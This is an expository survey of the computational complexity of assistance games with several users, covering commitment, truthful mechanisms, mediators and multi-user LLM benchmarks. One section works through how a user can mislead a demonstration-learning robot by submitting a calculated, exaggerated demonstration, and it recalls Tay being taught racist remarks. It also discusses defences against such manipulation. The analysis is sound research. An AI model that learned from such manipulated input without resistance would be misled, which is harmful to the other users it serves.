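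Assistance games don't satisfy the sharing assumption. In all five arrangements, every private observation becomes known to all players after a fixed delay, so a user's type would be public within d steps. In an assistance game, the other players learn a user's type only through her actions, and what they can infer from those actions depends on her strategy, as in the clip game. So no result in the table gives a fast way to compute an equilibrium for users whose tastes stay private.

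Private information can make approximation hard even with one human and a common payoff. An example is the game used earlier to prove that helping one person is PSPACE-hard, changed so that the robot sets every variable. The human's type is a clause, and she can only wait or stop. The best joint plan succeeds for the largest share of clauses that one assignment can satisfy, so finding a plan within 0.12 of the best is NP-hard (a derivation).

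This proof needs the number of types to grow. With few types, the planner can store an approximate belief instead of a window. Golowich and colleagues give the example of a decision maker who does not know which of two MDPs she is in, where the MDPs differ only in their rewards. Her belief is a single probability, so planning is easy. If we round probabilities to multiples of 0.1, there are 11 possible beliefs over two types, 92,378 over ten and about 20 million over twenty (derived by counting).

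A preference that never changes can still satisfy the forgetting condition if fresh evidence about it keeps arriving. In the door example, the victim does not move, but a rescuer with 20 recent signals can safely discard the older ones, since at least 11 of the 20 point to the right door 99.7 percent of the time (a derivation). But evidence about a person's preference arrives only while her behaviour depends on it. If a human shows the robot what she wants on the first day and then leaves it to work, a robot that remembers ten days will have forgotten her instructions by the twelfth.

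Even if she acts on her type at every step, her actions can separate all beliefs about it only if she has at least as many actions as there are types. If the chance of guessing her type correctly from one action is at least ρ for every type, then ρ is at most |Aᴴ|/|Θ|, which is 0.1 for 3 actions and 30 types (a derivation). Dobson and colleagues also assume that rewards depend only on what the planner sees, whereas here they depend on θ.

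Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, find a similar obstacle in fully observed games. If opponents' strategies depend only on the last K steps, a player can respond optimally using only those steps. But if the opponent's strategy is drawn at random from several of these at the start and the player is not told which, a fixed amount of memory may not be enough, and computing a best response is hard. A robot faces the same problem when its user has a fixed type that it doesn't know.

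Storing beliefs instead of windows solves the memory problem, but the beliefs still depend on the players' strategies. Rounding beliefs is also risky when payoffs conflict, because two nearly equal beliefs can lead to very different payoffs, as in the clip game.

Under Sang and Maheshwari's truncation, after ℓ steps players forget what they learned at the start, so a human who learns her type only once would forget what she wants. Reminding her of her type at every step fixes this, but the other players can still infer it only from her actions.

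Passing moods are easier to handle than permanent tastes. An assistant fits Sang and Maheshwari's example if it alone affects the state of the world and its users' moods are redrawn at random at every step. Slowly changing tastes fall between these two cases. If a taste survives each step with probability 0.9 and is otherwise redrawn, it survives 50 steps with a probability of only about 0.5 percent. Yet a user's recent actions are still evidence about her current taste, and how to interpret them depends on her strategy (a derivation).

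### What sharing reports would change

Suppose a fixed rule disclosed every human's type at the start. If everyone also sees the world state, nothing is hidden, and one can find a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time when the horizon is finite. If the humans and the robot instead receive only private signals about the world, as with the office assistant, they could share those signals and their actions one step later. Liu and Zhang's algorithm would then find an approximate correlated equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, as long as the joint signals are informative enough (a derivation).

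In Liu and Zhang's model, however, nobody decides what to share, because a fixed function of the players' private information, actions and observations determines what becomes common. A person who is asked for her preferences can choose her answer. Suppose the robot in the clip game asks human 1 for her type and believes her. Type 0.65 gets 50 from the robot's output if she answers honestly and 58.5 if she claims to be type 1 (a derivation), so her report is a strategic action, like her choice of clips. An assistant that automatically copies every sensor reading to all users comes closer to the model's assumption, since users do not choose what it shares, but sensors do not record users' preferences.

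## Does it get easier if the assistant can commit to a rule or mediate?

In the clip game, the robot waited to see what human 1 did and then made whatever maximised welfare given its belief at that moment. An assistant can work differently, because its designer fixes its policy in advance and can publish it, so users know how it will respond to anything they do. The assistant is then part of the rules of the game, and only the users still have choices to make.

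Game theorists call a player who commits to a rule the leader, and the players who respond followers. Commitment can improve the outcome because the leader can promise to do things that it would not want to do when the time comes. The designer then maximises welfare over a set of rules, given that users respond in their own interest, instead of searching for an equilibrium. For several kinds of assistant this is a linear program, though small changes to the problem can make it NP-hard.

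### Why honest reports are enough

An assistant could ask its users anything and respond in any way, but the revelation principle lets its designer consider only rules that ask users for their types and give them no reason to lie. Conitzer and Sandholm (2014), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, explain why with an imaginary layer of software. Suppose an assistant follows some complicated procedure, and each user has worked out her best response to it, given her type and the others' responses. The software asks each user for her type and then responds to the procedure as she would have. She has no reason to lie to the software, because it already acts in her interest. The software and the procedure together therefore form a rule that receives honest answers and produces the same outcome as the original procedure.

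A rule is incentive compatible if no human gains by misreporting her type. In the strict version, honesty is best for her whatever the others report. In the weaker version, called Bayes–Nash, honesty is best on average if the others are honest too. The strict version still holds when the others behave irrationally, but requiring it may reduce welfare.

The principle depends on the robot committing to its rule. Without commitment, a robot that learned the users' true types might respond differently from the original procedure, which would give users a reason to lie. The principle also doesn't remove the loss in performance that can come from having to induce honesty, since the honest rule does only as well as the procedure it replaces.

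### A linear program for an assistant that acts alone

Suppose that the humans report their types at the start and do nothing else, while the robot chooses every action and everyone sees the state. A linear program then finds the best incentive-compatible rule (a derivation). Let r be a list of reported types, one per human. For each r, let xᵣ(t, s, a) be the probability that the state is s at step t and the robot takes action a. These visit frequencies cannot be negative, and they must satisfy two flow constraints:

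Σₐ xᵣ(1, s, a) = b₀(s)

Σₐ xᵣ(t + 1, s′, a) = Σ over s and a of P(s′ | s, a) · xᵣ(t, s, a)

The constraints ensure that the frequencies agree with how the world moves between states. Any frequencies that satisfy them come from a policy. In state s at step t, the robot takes action a with probability xᵣ(t, s, a) divided by the total for that state and step. If the reports are r, a human of type θᵢ expects a total reward of

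Uᵢ(θᵢ; r) = Σ over t, s and a of xᵣ(t, s, a) · Rᵢ(s, a; θᵢ)

Let p(θ) be the probability of the type profile θ, and let θ₋ᵢ stand for the types of everyone but human i. The program maximises the expected welfare Σ_θ p(θ) Σᵢ Uᵢ(θᵢ; θ). For every human i, every type θᵢ and every lie r̂ᵢ, it also requires

Σ over θ₋ᵢ of p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) · [ Uᵢ(θᵢ; θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(θᵢ; r̂ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0

Each of these expressions is a sum of the unknown frequencies with known weights, so the problem is linear. The designer doesn't need to work out what the robot believes, because honest reports reveal the types. Without commitment, she had to find beliefs and behaviour together as a fixed point.

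With 100 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, each list of reports has 10,000 unknowns. Two humans with ten types each have 100 possible lists, which makes a million unknowns and only 180 truth-telling constraints. Standard software can easily handle a program of that size. Ten such humans have ten billion lists and 10¹⁴ unknowns. The program's size is therefore polynomial for a fixed number of humans but grows exponentially with that number. If the humans are interchangeable, the rule needs only the number of them who reported each type, because averaging a truthful rule over all relabellings of the people leaves it truthful and equally good (a derivation). This reduces the ten billion lists to 92,378.

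A discounted game with no last step is no harder. One drops t from the frequencies and replaces the flow constraints with

Σₐ xᵣ(s′, a) = b₀(s′) + γ · Σ over s and a of P(s′ | s, a) · xᵣ(s, a)

and the program finds the best rule exactly. For each list of reports, the robot can follow a stationary policy (a derivation). When several players act in such a game, finding a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard. That difficulty disappears here because nobody but the robot acts.

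Committing to a rule may make the problem easier only if the rule can randomise. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that finding the best deterministic rule is NP-complete even for a single decision that affects two people, with welfare as the goal. This holds whether incentive compatibility is required in dominant strategies or in Bayes-Nash equilibrium. If the rule may randomise, linear programming solves the same problem.

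In their proof for the strict version, each person's type is a node in a network. If both people report the same node, the rule picks either a good outcome, worth 2 to each, or a poor one, worth 1 to each. If they report two linked nodes, one of them gets a huge payoff and the other gets 1. If two linked nodes both have the good outcome, the person due to get 1 would rather claim the other person's node and get 2. A truthful deterministic rule can therefore give the good outcome only to nodes with no links between them. Finding the largest such set is NP-hard, which is why finding the best deterministic rule is hard. If a coin toss decides who gets the huge payoff, each person expects far more than 2 by being honest, so every node can have the good outcome and no search is needed (a derivation).

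### The best honest rule for the supply cupboard

In the clip game where human 1 only reports whether θ₁ is 0.65 or 1, the program for finding the best rule has six unknowns, the probabilities of the robot's three outputs after each report. The best truthful rule ignores the report and makes 90 clips, for an average welfare of 101.25. A robot that knew θ₁ would achieve 108.5.

To prove that no truthful rule does better, we use the condition that type 0.65 must not gain by claiming to be type 1. Under a truthful rule, the amount she would lose by lying is therefore never negative, so adding 0.9 times that amount to the average welfare gives a sum at least as large as the welfare. The sum also splits into one part for each report (a derivation).

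| The robot makes | Part for the report 0.65 | Part for the report 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 clips | 42.75 + 52.65 = 95.4 | 58.5 − 52.65 = 5.85 |
| 50 of each | 50 + 45 = 95 | 50 − 45 = 5 |
| 90 staples | 47.25 + 28.35 = 75.6 | 31.5 − 28.35 = 3.15 |

In each column, the first number is half the welfare of that output, since each type has probability one half. The second is 0.9 times the output's value to a person of type 0.65. The largest entries are 95.4 and 5.85, which add up to 101.25. No truthful rule, randomised or not, can exceed this, and by the revelation principle neither can any other way of questioning human 1. The missing 7.25 is lost because she has an incentive to lie, so a faster computer would not recover it. The same weight of 0.9 shows that letting the rule depend on the two items human 1 makes for herself wouldn't help (a derivation).

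Commitment gains nothing in this example, since the robot's output was already worth 101.25 in every equilibrium of the original game. It does help if θ₂ is 0.4 instead of 0.3 and θ₁ is 1 with probability only 0.1. Without commitment, the robot would make 90 clips if it believed human 1 was type 1. Type 0.65 would therefore also claim to be type 1, so the robot would learn nothing and would always make 50 of each, for a welfare of 100.

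A robot that can commit to a rule can announce that anyone who claims to be type 1 will get 90 clips with probability 0.685 and 90 staples otherwise. Type 0.65 values that gamble at 50, the same as the even mix, so she has no reason to lie. Type 1 values it at 61.7 and accepts it. Average welfare rises to 100.33, which no deterministic truthful rule can match (a derivation). The gain is small because the robot sometimes has to make 90 staples for someone who has no use for them. If it could back out at that point, it would, and type 0.65 would then gain by lying.

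Payments recover much more welfare. In the original example, suppose that whenever human 1 claims to be type 1, the rule makes her pay human 2 an amount worth 23, which is exactly what human 2 loses when the robot switches from the even mix to clips. Type 0.65 then gets 50 by being honest and 58.5 − 23 = 35.5 by lying, while type 1 gets 90 − 23 = 67 by being honest and 50 by lying. Both types are therefore honest, and welfare reaches 108.5 (a derivation).

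The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism charges people for the losses they impose on others. *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (2024) describes it as the standard way to maximise welfare while keeping people honest. It requires everyone to value money in the same way and independently of everything else, an assumption that Conitzer and Sandholm call "quite unrealistic". Colleagues who share an office assistant may also not want to pay one another.

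### Private information that keeps changing

If a user's preferences change, or she learns things during the game that the assistant cannot see, she has to report repeatedly. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design*, study this problem with a single user. Their example is a company that sets a research group's pay and headcount based on the group's annual reports, although the group cares only about its pay. In their model, only the user sees the state, and the leader chooses every action.

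The best rule may have to remember past reports. Suppose a user wants a room in each of two weeks. Each week the room is worth 5 or 1 to her, with equal probability, and the assistant's payoff from giving it to her is that value minus 3. If the assistant responds only to the current report, she always claims that the room is worth 5, and the assistant averages 0 at best. If it tells her that she can have the room only once, she takes it in the first week if it is worth 5 and otherwise waits. The assistant gains 2 if she takes it in the first week and an average of 0 if she waits, so its overall average is 1 (derived here). Zhang and Conitzer prove that rules without memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule.

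Their linear program has one unknown for each combination of a history of reports and actions, a current report, and an action. Its flow constraints resemble those above. They show that the truth-telling constraints need only rule out a single lie followed by honest reports. Further linear constraints can cover payments or guarantee that the user never does better by leaving.

The program's size is polynomial if the number of steps is fixed, but it grows exponentially with that number. The research group in the example has six possible reports a year. If the company also has six possible responses, there are about 60 million histories over five years and 3.7 × 10¹⁵ over ten (derived by counting).

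For long horizons, Zhang and Conitzer prove that guaranteeing more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the best value is NP-hard for any ε > 0. The formula example from the discussion of approximation gives a short argument for this (a derivation). Suppose the user knows the hidden clause and loses 1 if it holds at the end. She can always report as if her clause were some particular one, so the assistant learns nothing useful from her and does no better than the planner who never got evidence about the clause.

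The program for fixed types avoids this difficulty because everyone sees the state, and a type affects only how much a person values what happens. In the formula problem, the assistant cannot see whether the clause already holds, and each of its actions can change that.

The problem is easier if the user cares only about the present step. The best rule then needs only the current report, the time, and the previous state and action, and Zhang and Conitzer find it in time proportional to the horizon. This might suit an assistant at a help desk where each visitor comes once, but it wouldn't suit one that the same colleagues use for years.

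Requiring a deterministic rule also makes the problem hard when decisions are made over time. *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues, 2014) considers a seller who offers a buyer one item now and another later. The buyer knows what the first item is worth to her but not yet what the second will be worth. Finding the deterministic rule with the highest expected revenue is NP-hard. According to Zhang and Conitzer, the same paper gives a polynomial-size linear program for randomised rules when the numbers of buyers and periods are fixed and the buyers are independent.

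### When the humans act too

In most assistance games, the humans also do part of the work. The assistant can then act as a mediator that collects the players' private reports and sends each player a recommendation. It has to make sure that users report honestly and follow its recommendations, and checking the two separately is not enough.

Suppose an assistant gives 3 hours of computing time to anyone who reports a small project and 5 hours to anyone who reports a large one. It recommends that each person spend the time on the project she reported, but it cannot see whether she does. Each hour is worth 1 to her if she spends it on her real project and nothing otherwise. A person with a small project gets 3 if she reports honestly and follows the recommendation. If she only lies or only disobeys, she gets nothing. But if she claims to have a large project and spends the 5 hours on her small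 one, she gets 5 (a derivation). A rule therefore has to deter lying and disobeying together as well as separately.

Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, show that one can find the best mediated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. Their method works as follows:

1. Add the mediator to the game as an extra player who receives messages, remembers them and recommends actions.
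2. Assume that the human players are honest and obedient, and treat only the mediator's strategy as unknown.
3. For each player, require that no mixture of lies and disobedience does better for her while the others stay honest and obedient.
4. Maximise welfare, or any other goal, under these conditions with a linear program.

The enlarged game stays manageable because an equilibrium only has to deter players who deviate alone. The mediator doesn't need a plan for two players lying at once, so the number of nodes in the enlarged tree is at most roughly the number in the original tree times the number of sequences of information and actions that the players can have.

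This is easier than finding the best correlated equilibrium, which is NP-hard in the size of the tree. Zhang and Sandholm attribute the difference to the mediator's memory. In a standard correlated equilibrium with step-by-step recommendations, the mediator effectively remembers only what it has exchanged with the player it is now advising, so it can't pass information between players or base its advice to one on what another has told it.

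But the tree can be exponentially larger than the game's tables. With two players who each have two actions and two possible observations, there are about 73 billion joint histories over ten steps. Multiplying by the players' sequences gives a bound of around 10¹⁷ for the enlarged tree, before counting hidden states. For a short-horizon POSG with a fixed number of players, this method places the welfare question in EXP. The same question is NEXP-complete for two players if the device that recommends actions does not learn what they have seen. If the players share a payoff, they have no reason to lie to the mediator, which can then plan as a single decision maker. The problem is then PSPACE-complete (derivations).

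Some users can back up their reports with evidence, such as a calendar entry. Zhang and Sandholm cover this case too, as long as anyone who can pretend to have certain information can also send every message available to someone who really has it. Without this condition, the revelation principle can fail. If players can withhold information but cannot lie, the linear program is only slightly larger than the game tree. An assistant that reads its users' calendars, with their permission, therefore has an easier problem than one that has to ask.

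### When the assistant acts alongside its users

A robot often acts alongside its users as well as advising them. The table shows when one can compute the best commitment for such a leader.

| Game | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, payoffs known | one follower, or any number if the leader sends signals | two or more followers without signals |
| One-shot, follower has a private type | she reports her type first (derived) | she does not report |
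| Two players take turns, nothing hidden | recommendations given step by step | no recommendations, or a whole plan at the start |
| Long game with no last step | signals, small errors allowed, fixed number of followers | exact optimum, or stationary rules |

*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies one-shot games in which the leader can commit to payments as well as actions.

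| The follower picks | If the leader plays Top | If the leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Left | she gets −1, he gets 0 | she gets 2, he gets 0 |
| Middle | she gets −1, he gets −2 | she gets 0, he gets 2 |
| Right | she gets −1, he gets 0 | she gets 0, he gets 1 |

Bottom is always better for the leader, so in the only equilibrium without commitment she plays Bottom, the follower plays Middle, and she gets 0. Suppose instead that she commits to playing Top one third of the time and promises to pay the follower 1 whenever the outcome is Bottom and Left. All three of his choices are then worth ⅔ to him. If he breaks the tie in her favour by playing Left, she gets ⅓ on average. Neither the mixture nor the payment alone would give her a positive payoff.

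With one follower, Sauerberg and Oesterheld find the leader's best combination of strategy and promised payments by solving one linear program for each action the follower might take. With two followers the problem is NP-hard, even if the leader has only one action and can only promise payments. The followers then play a game between themselves, and the leader has to find payments that create a good Nash equilibrium. If she can also send them signals that depend on her own action, she only needs a correlated equilibrium, and a linear program finds the best commitment for any number of followers.

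The problem is also NP-hard when a single follower has a private type, whether or not the leader can send signals. Here the leader makes one commitment for all types, and each type responds in her own way. A designer can avoid this hardness by letting the follower report her type first and answering each report with its own mixed strategy and recommended action. Without payments, the conditions for honesty and obedience are then linear, so a linear program of polynomial size finds the best rule (a derivation). Asking users what they want therefore gives the designer information and also makes her computation easier.

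Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2024), in *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation*, give algorithms for longer games in which two players take turns and see everything. The algorithms run in time polynomial in the number of states instead of the size of the game tree. They illustrate the difference with a version of Nim in which players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile. With 50 matches, the game has about 100 states but more than 20 billion ways to play out (derived by counting).

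For each state and action, Zhang and colleagues consider a curve showing the best trade-off between the two players' future payoffs, given that both must be willing to follow the recommendations. The curve may have exponentially many corners, so the algorithm computes only the points it needs. It finds the leader's best commitment exactly. When neither player can commit, it finds a nearly best correlated equilibrium, and each extra digit of accuracy adds only a modest amount of computation. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, a 2015 paper, had listed the best correlated commitment for games described by states as an open problem, and the result appears to settle it for two players.

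The difficulty of finding the best commitment depends on when the leader gives recommendations. The problem is NP-hard, even for two players with no hidden information, if the leader gives no recommendations or reveals the follower's whole plan at the start. A follower who knows her whole plan can see in advance when following it would mean giving something up, and can deviate before that point.

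*Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, by Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, studies how a leader should commit in games with no last step. According to *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022), they proved that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard for two players, and that finding an approximate one takes polynomial time if the leader can signal to the follower throughout the game.

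Gan and Majumdar's algorithm extends this to several followers. Its coordinator may also take actions and maximise its own reward, so it can represent a robot that knows its users' types and maximises their welfare. The robot doesn't have to write down its whole policy, which would cover exponentially many histories, because it can compute each recommendation from the stored payoffs when it is needed.

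Gan and Majumdar also prove that finding a nearly optimal stationary rule is NP-hard, even with two followers, at most four actions per player and only three steps, and even if followers may pass up small gains. The best rule can also require irrational probabilities. In a two-follower game they construct, the leader can get ½ with irrational probabilities but only −½ with any rule whose probabilities are fractions. A computer that stores probabilities as fractions therefore cannot come close to the best rule for that game unless the followers tolerate a small loss.

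## How hard is the assistance game with several people, and what follows for building such an assistant?

The linear programs for committed assistants work because they limit what users can do. If users keep acting alongside a robot that makes no commitments, they are playing the full game, which Fickinger and colleagues call a multi-principal assistance game. (A principal is a person on whose behalf someone else acts.) Everyone sees the state and all actions, each human knows only her own type and maximises her own reward, and the robot maximises the sum of the rewards. Fickinger and colleagues do not classify the game's complexity, and no later paper seems to have done so, but results about other games give some bounds.

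### Bounds on the full game

Suppose the robot can only stand idle and each human has a single type. The humans then play a game with no hidden information, which can be any general-sum game. Finding a Nash equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard, and deciding whether there is one with a given welfare is NP-hard (a derivation). With one human of a known type, the robot would face an MDP, which it could solve in polynomial time. So a second person can make the problem hard even if the robot knows exactly what both people want.

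Private types add to the difficulty. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether a one-shot game with private types has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Without private types, one can check every entry of the payoff table, which has 10,000 entries for two players with 100 actions each. Over many steps, the question about good equilibria becomes PSPACE-hard, because the full game includes the one-human game as the case where the second human has one action and a payoff that is always 0. Human 1 and the robot then share a payoff, so their best joint plan is the best equilibrium (a derivation).

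The proof that team planning is NEXP-hard does not directly apply to the assistance game. In the tiling game, each player privately learns a new digit at every step, so a small game can represent a huge board. In the assistance game, each human's only private information is her type, and the game's tables list every type, so a million possible types would need tables with at least a million entries. A different proof might still show that the problem is harder than PSPACE.

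We can get an upper bound by treating the assistance game as a POSG in which each human's private observation is her type. If the horizon is short and the number of humans is fixed, exponential memory is enough to decide whether a good equilibrium exists. It is easier to distinguish games that have an equilibrium of welfare K from games that have no ε-equilibrium of welfare K − ε. This problem is in NEXP, because a computer can guess strategies with rounded probabilities and check them in exponential time (a derivation).

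An assistant that can talk to each user separately has a computational advantage over one that can only post in a shared channel. Suppose the assistant makes an announcement that everyone hears, and then the users play a one-shot game. They must play a Nash equilibrium after each announcement, so their average welfare cannot exceed that of the best Nash equilibrium, which is still NP-hard to find. If the assistant instead commits to sending each user a private recommendation, it can use the best correlated equilibrium, which linear programming finds (a derivation). In Conitzer and Sandholm's game with three variables and eight clauses, this raises the welfare from 0 to 2.

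### Misleading the robot is easy

Finding an equilibrium requires finding strategies for everyone at once. A user who wants to mislead the robot has an easier task, because she can take the robot's method and the other users' behaviour as given and plan only for herself. Fickinger and colleagues analyse this user's problem for a common type of robot that learns from demonstrations.

Their robot assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps she spends in each place, and that people choose better paths more often than worse ones. It pools the demonstrations of all N humans and picks the weights that make them most likely. With those weights, the features that the model expects are equal to the average features of the demonstrations. A human who wants the robot to adopt her own weights can therefore work backwards:

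1. Compute the features that the model expects of someone with her tastes, and multiply them by N.
2. Subtract the features of everyone else's demonstrations. The result is her target.
3. Find the path whose features are closest to the target, by minimising the sum of the squared differences.

The unknowns in the last step are visit frequencies, subject to the same kind of flow constraints as in the program for users who only report. These constraints are linear, and minimising a sum of squares under linear constraints takes polynomial time.

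For example, suppose two humans each demonstrate for ten steps, dividing their time between places A and B (a derivation). Human 1 spends seven steps at A. Under the model, someone with human 2's tastes would spend four steps at A. If she does, the pooled share for A is 11 out of 20, so the robot infers that A is better and spends all its time there. She should instead spend 2 · 4 − 7 = 1 step at A and nine at B. The pooled share for A is then 8 out of 20, the same as four out of ten, so the robot infers her tastes and goes to B. On the model's scale, human 1's preference for A is about twice as strong as human 2's preference for B, so B is the worse choice.

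One person's influence shrinks as the group grows. If nine others each spent seven steps at A, human 2's target would be 40 − 63 = −23 steps, which is impossible. Even if she spent no steps at A, the pooled share would be 63 percent, and the robot would still go to A.

Fickinger and colleagues tested the attack with two simulated humans on a five-by-six grid, with three features and 40 steps. Human 2 valued the first two features almost equally and the third not at all. When human 1 valued only the first feature, human 2 did best by acting honestly. When human 1 valued only the third, the solver found a misleading path that was better for human 2. The solver was fast, but it used human 1's demonstration as an input, which a real user might not be able to see. The test doesn't show whether people would think of such a strategy themselves.

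### Why no clever rule fixes this in general

Human 2 gains by exaggerating only because the robot optimises the reward it inferred. The robot could remove this incentive by copying one of the demonstrations, chosen at random. Its average behaviour would still match the pooled features, but her demonstration would affect the robot's behaviour only when the robot copied it, so she would want it to be as good for her as possible (a derivation).

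A theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 implies that few other rules are safe. A rule is straightforward if each person has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that, if people may have any preferences, every straightforward rule is a random mixture of rules that each either allow only two possible outcomes, as in a majority vote between two options, or let a single person determine the outcome. Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem to robots by treating demonstrations as votes and the robot's possible paths as the outcomes.

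Letting a randomly chosen person decide gives people no reason to misreport their preferences, but it can be wasteful. In the clip game, human 1 would always choose 90 clips and human 2 would choose 90 staples, for an average welfare of 90. A robot that ignores both people and makes 90 clips achieves 101.25 (a derivation).

The theorem does not rule out the truthful rules that linear programming finds, because those rules need to work only for the listed types and the designer can accept rules under which honesty is best on average. It also does not apply to rules with payments, which restrict preferences by assuming that people value money in the same way.

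Fickinger and colleagues propose another escape, in which the robot learns from work that matters to the people doing it. Their condition for honesty is that the weight β of a human's own work exceeds the largest single-step reward M, which fits a robot that acts for one step. Over T steps, the robot's work can be worth up to T · M to her, so the same argument requires β to exceed T · M (a derivation). For example, in a ten-step task with rewards of 0 or 1 and a β of 2, a misleading demonstration that reduces a human's own reward by one unit loses her 2 but might gain her up to 10 from the robot. In a gridworld test, one of the humans became honest when β rose above 100, and welfare increased significantly.

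Their plurality vote shows why even a small β helps. As β rises from 0 to 1, the share of tastes that reward insincere voting falls from a third to a ninth. Suppose a voter's values for the three options add up to 1, and the other two voters choose different options that she likes less. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, which is worth ⅓ to her on average, and switching to her second choice makes it win. With β equal to 0, she therefore gains by switching if her second choice is worth more than ⅓. A voter with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would switch, because 0.4 is more than 0.33. With β equal to 1, she also receives the option she votes for. Switching then gives the same voter 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and honesty gives her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, so she votes honestly (a derivation).

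The chatbot Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, illustrates the opposite extreme. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences for their writers.

### Honest choices may hide the best compromise

Some of the welfare loss does not come from lying. In their first paper on these games, Fickinger and colleagues consider a robot that repeatedly picks one of several options for a group. It can let any of the humans choose instead, and it sees what they choose but not how much they like it. After a while, it commits to one option. With one perfectly rational human, no welfare is lost, because her first choice reveals the best option. With several humans, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

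For example, suppose human 1 values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and human 2 values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has a total welfare of 0.8, and the others have 0.6 each. But neither human ever chooses the middle option, so a robot that follows their choices loses 0.2 of welfare per round, or 20 over 100 rounds (a derivation).

To learn more than people's favourites, Fickinger and colleagues propose a robot that carries out a human's choice only if she has not chosen that option before. A person who prefers rewards sooner will then go through the options in order of preference. Each option scores 1 for every first place, ½ for every second place, ⅓ for every third place and so on. Half the time, the robot picks an option with probability proportional to its score, and otherwise it gives every option an equal chance. In the example, the middle option scores 1 and the others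 4/3 each, so the robot picks the best compromise about 30 percent of the time (a derivation). Fickinger and colleagues prove that with M options, the best possible welfare is at most about √(M log M) times what this method achieves on average. This guarantee is weak, since the factor is about 21 for 100 options, ignoring constants.

### Users who disagree about the facts

People who share an assistant may also have different beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows how this changes what they should want from the assistant. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will either split a cake between them or give it all to one of them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will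 be green.

If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 · 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy in advance because it works like a bet that each expects to win. A robot that maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs with fixed weights cannot follow this policy, because the colour of the cake would not affect its choice.

Critch and Russell look for Pareto-optimal policies, which cannot be improved for one user without making another worse off. They describe each user's payoffs and beliefs as a separate POMDP and combine these into one. In the combined POMDP, a user is first drawn at random, with probabilities equal to the initial weights, and the world then behaves as that user expects. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is optimal for the combined POMDP under some choice of weights. The combined POMDP has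 as many states as the users' models have in total, for example 2,000 for two models with 1,000 each. Finding an optimal policy for given weights is therefore PSPACE-complete for short horizons, as it is with one user (a derivation).

In effect, the robot multiplies each user's weight by the probability that user gave to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights are then in the ratio 9 to 1. The ratio can become extreme over time. If two users start with equal weights, and each day one gives probability 0.6 to what happens while the other gives it 0.5, the first user's weight is about 38 times the other's after 20 days (derived here). Critch and Russell note that the users must still be willing to uphold the agreement after it has settled their bets.

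Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and observed the bet-settling behaviour in a small environment. All this work assumes that the users' payoffs and beliefs are common knowledge and that only the robot acts, so it leaves out private types and users who act for themselves, the two features that make the full game difficult.

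### How current assistants handle several users

Assistants built on large language models (LLMs) are usually designed for one user. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of what happens when these assistants involve other people, for instance when a family shares an assistant or when an assistant's memory contains information about someone who never uses it. They found that memory, personalisation and authority often still centre on the original user.

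In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on three tasks with simulated users. In the first, users with different levels of authority give instructions that may conflict. For example, a chief executive halts the development of a new model while an engineer asks the assistant to continue it. The assistant must choose and carry out the instructions that the hierarchy and the company's interests support. In the second, the assistant guards confidential data, such as salaries, while users with and without permission ask for it. In the third, it must find a meeting time by asking participants when they are free. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the models.

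| Model | Picks the right instructions | Protects private data | Serves authorised requests | Arranges a valid meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.2 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 22.9 |

The models carried out instructions less accurately when users' instructions conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 percent with compatible instructions to 86.8 percent with conflicting ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86 to 62 percent. The models also protected privacy less well in long conversations, with Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score dropping from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds. The best model at arranging meetings failed a fifth of the time, and it did worse when participants revealed their availability gradually.

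Computational complexity does not explain these failures. Yang and colleagues fixed the priorities and permissions in advance, so the models had to follow a stated policy rather than find an equilibrium. They leave weighing users' preferences against one another to future work. The users were simulated, although human raters found a sample of the data-access and meeting scenarios plausible.

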